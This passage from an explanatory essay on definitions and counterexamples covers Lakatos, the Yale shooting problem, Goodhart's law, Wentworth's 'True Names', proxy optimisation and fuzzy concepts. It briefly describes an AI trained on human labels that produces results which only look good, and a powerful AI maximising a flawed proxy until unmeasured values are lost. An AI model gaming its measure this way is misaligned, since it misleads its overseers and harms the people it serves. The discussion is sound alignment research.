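- Exception-barring retreats to safe cases, such as solids without dents or holes. The formula is true of these, but it is also true of many solids with dents, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).
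- Monster-adjustment redescribes the awkward solid. One star-shaped solid gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are 12 interlocking five-pointed stars, but 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 if they are the 60 triangles visible from outside.
- Lemma-incorporation looks for the step in the proof that fails and makes it a condition of the theorem.

Lakatos preferred the last of these. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes a face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This works for the L-shaped block but not for the picture frame, so the frame shows that the theorem had assumed the surface could be flattened this way. Mathematicians later found that a closed surface with g holes through it has V − E + F = 2 − 2g, if none of its faces is ring-shaped. The frame has one hole, so this more general formula correctly gives 0 for what had been a counterexample to the old one.

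Definitions of everyday concepts can also be defended by monster-barring and monster-adjustment. Adding variables to a causal model until a definition gives the right answer may be a fair correction, but we learn little from it unless the definition's defenders can say in advance which variables a model needs. Critics of Euler's formula could look for the faulty assumption in its proof, but these definitions usually have no proof, so critics have to find the faulty assumption in some other way.

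### The Yale shooting problem

AI researchers found such an assumption in 1986, using an example about a gun, while trying to formalise default reasoning. In default reasoning, people draw a conclusion unless something counts against it. For example, we assume that a parked car is still where we left it. A program needs defaults like this because nobody can list everything that each action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

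Several logics dealt with this by assuming as few exceptions as possible. In simplified form, one rule states that facts persist:

if fact f is true before action a, and f is not an exception for a at that point, then f is still true afterwards.

In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) pointed out that researchers had seldom applied nonmonotonic logics to practical problems to see whether they gave the expected results. They tried a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man who was alive at the start. One rule states that if a loaded gun is fired at a living man, he dies, which makes "alive" an exception to the default that facts persist.

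| | Expected version | Unexpected version |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun is loaded | The gun is loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | The man dies | The man survives |
| Exceptions | "Alive" fails to persist | "Loaded" fails to persist |

Everyone who hears the story expects the man to die, but the version in which he survives also has just one exception. If "alive" persists through the shooting, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired, so "loaded" must have failed to persist during the wait. Neither version's exceptions include all of the other's, so both count as equally good in these logics. It follows only that the man died or the gun became unloaded.

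Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem did not depend on which of the logics one used or how one represented time. They published a fuller version as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). So many replies followed that Baker and Ginsberg began *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989) by wondering what another could contribute.

One small story could count so heavily against the logics partly because it was the kind of problem they were meant to solve, and nobody disputed the right answer. It also showed why they failed. Counting exceptions ignores what causes what, so a logic can avoid an exception that has a cause by allowing an earlier one that has none. The same thing happens if someone fills a bath, waits, and drops a book into it, since the logics allow the water to have drained away during the wait. Critics who understand this mechanism don't need to test the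 thousands of possible models that Glymour and colleagues counted for actual causation.

Knowing the mechanism also helped researchers look for repairs. One proposal was to prefer versions of the story in which exceptions happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer about the gun, but Henry Kautz noticed that it fails for a parked car that is gone when its owner returns. The car could have been stolen at any time, but the rule implies that it was stolen at the last possible moment. Baker and Ginsberg suggested that whether a situation is exceptional should not depend on how it arose. Shooting a living man with a loaded gun is then exceptional even if it never happens in the story, so unloading the gun no longer avoids an exception.

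### When someone searches for the faults

Hanks and McDermott had to invent their story, and a program might have run for years without meeting a case like it. A definition is more likely to fail when people or machines are rewarded for satisfying it. According to a well-known story, Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding total weight, they got huge nails that were also useless. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

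Suppose 1,000 options satisfy a definition of a good option, but the only false positives are the ten with the highest scores.

| How someone chooses | Chance of a bad choice |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 1% |
| At random from the 100 with the highest scores | 10% |
| Always the highest score | 100% |

If critics find nine of the ten false positives and the definition is revised to exclude them, the random chooser's error falls to about 0.1%, but the maximiser still chooses badly every time. If the ten had been scattered randomly through the ranking, the maximiser would have had only a 1% chance of choosing one. So the number of false positives matters less than whether the search ends up at one. It often does, because satisfying a formula can be easier than providing what it stands for. For example, a factory can make more nails from the same steel if the nails are too small to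 hold anything together.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, applied this argument to AI in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). If developers train a powerful AI to produce results that people label as good, it may produce results that only look good. Wentworth therefore wants researchers to find the "True Names" of concepts such as goals and human values, which are mathematical formulations that still work when something optimises hard against them.

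Wentworth's example is a device that leaks radio signals. Its designers might require zero correlation between the leaked signal and the signals inside. But suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y is X². The correlation is zero, because 1 and −1 cancel out, yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that X is 0. A stronger requirement is zero mutual information:

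I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] = 0.

This holds only if X and Y are independent. In the example, their mutual information is about 0.92 bits, so the device fails. If it were zero, the eavesdropper could learn nothing about X from Y alone.

Readers objected that nobody can confirm this from a limited sample. If two unrelated coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, they look perfectly related. Wentworth replied that approximations are acceptable as long as they hold everywhere. Suppose a formula's score û is always within ε of the true value u. If option a has the highest score and option b is really the best, then

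u(a) ≥ û(a) − ε ≥ û(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε,

so maximising the score loses at most 2ε. Goodhart's law is a problem when a formula is accurate for familiar cases and badly wrong for others. This is a good answer about approximation, but someone still has to show that the formula is accurate in cases that nobody has seen.

Another reader pointed out that an eavesdropper may have more than the radio signal. Suppose a secret key is a random bit, the radio leaks another random bit, and the device uses extra power only when the two differ. Neither the radio signal nor the power use reveals anything about the key alone, but together they reveal it completely. Zero mutual information with the radio signal is therefore the right condition only for an eavesdropper who can't measure anything else. Alice's employer exploited the same gap by combining two k-anonymous tables.

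A True Name can also be impractical. Shannon's perfect secrecy requires zero mutual information between a message and its encrypted form, but achieving this takes such long keys that cryptographers mostly use weaker definitions. Wentworth's example shows that some concepts have formulations that withstand optimisation, but it is weak evidence that human values have one. He suggests that researchers test any candidate by showing, through both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

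Maximising a flawed measure isn't always worse than doing nothing. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model in which value depends on several features and a proxy measures only some of them. If increasing one feature leaves fewer resources for the others, maximising the proxy eventually reduces every unmeasured feature to its minimum.

In one of Neth's examples, total value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The best result is about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. Someone who measures only happiness ends up with x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2. Neth concludes that maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now if some unmeasured feature matters so much that nothing could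 make up for losing it.

Neth considers optimizing a proxy only until the true value starts to fall. This works only if someone can tell that the true value is falling, and people often use a proxy because they can't measure the true value. He also defends critics who "move the goalposts" when an AI passes a test of intelligence. If the test was only a proxy, a system that passes without being generally intelligent shows how the test should change.

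### Concepts that may be too irregular

In *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* (2023), Vojtěch Kovařík argues, with low confidence, that some concepts, such as cooperation, may not have a True Name. People probably first used the word "cooperation" for a few practices that improved their dealings with each other, then extended it to similar practices, partly by accident. If so, a formula that matched every use of the word would have to be complicated enough to reproduce those accidents, and any short definition will fail in some cases.

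Simple definitions of cooperation fail. If cooperation means maximising everyone's total welfare, two people who never meet could be cooperating. If the definition also requires them to interact, a rich man who is forced to give money to the poor may count as cooperating with them. Both definitions can also leave out members of a mafia, who cooperate with one another while making everyone else worse off.

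Kovařík recommends defining cooperation separately for particular settings and rechecking the definition before using it in a new setting. He warns against assuming that a definition that works perfectly in one setting is suitable everywhere, and against forgetting that the original concept was different from the definition.

One reader replied that researchers should look for exact concepts that are close to a vague one and serve its purposes better, rather than for an exact definition of the vague concept itself. Mathematicians did this with functions and polyhedra, without discovering what the old words had "really" meant. Another reader compared cooperation to the size of a set. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers if we compare sets by pairing off their members (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on), but fewer if we count a set as larger than any other set it contains. Both definitions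 are exact and useful, and nobody expects to find out which is the true one.

Kovařík agreed that researchers should look for nearby concepts, as long as they remember that these won't capture everything they wanted. A third reader was more worried that a simple concept that is close enough for mathematics might leave out something vital about people or societies. These positions are compatible if the formula is a tool for analysis, but they conflict if a powerful AI is going to maximise it, because whatever the formula leaves out may then be lost.

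### Questions to ask about a definition

None of these authors offers a complete test for weighing a counterexample. The four questions below draw on their arguments and on what happened to definitions such as k-anonymity and polynomial time.

How much a counterexample should count depends partly on who or what selects the cases to which the definition is applied. If the cases arise without regard to the definition, its error rate is a reasonable guide, as when researchers use BMI in a population survey. If an attacker, a company or an AI benefits from finding false positives, a single one that is easy to find can be enough to reject the definition. An imaginary case then deserves as much weight as a real one, because someone may make it real.

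How much a counterexample should count depends partly on which kind of error does more harm. When a hospital uses a definition of privacy to decide which tables to publish, a false positive can expose patients permanently, while a false negative delays some research. Engineers who use a definition to find the cause of a fault can tolerate many false positives, because each wastes only a little of their time.

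A counterexample should count for more if it shows a pattern. To test this, critics should try to explain what produced the wrong answer and use that explanation to predict another failure. The bath example passes this test for the Yale shooting problem. If nobody can find a second case without copying the details of the first, the counterexample is more likely to be an oddity, or the intuition behind it may be mistaken.

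*What theorems or methods would a repair lose?* Polynomial time counts an algorithm that takes n^100 steps as efficient. Computer scientists kept the definition anyway because the obvious repair, capping the exponent, would have lost them many theorems. When a repair would lose this much, it may be better to keep the definition and add another for the cases it handles badly. If researchers can remove the fault and keep the theorems, as they did when Martin-Löf's definition of randomness replaced von Mises's, they have little reason to keep the old definition.
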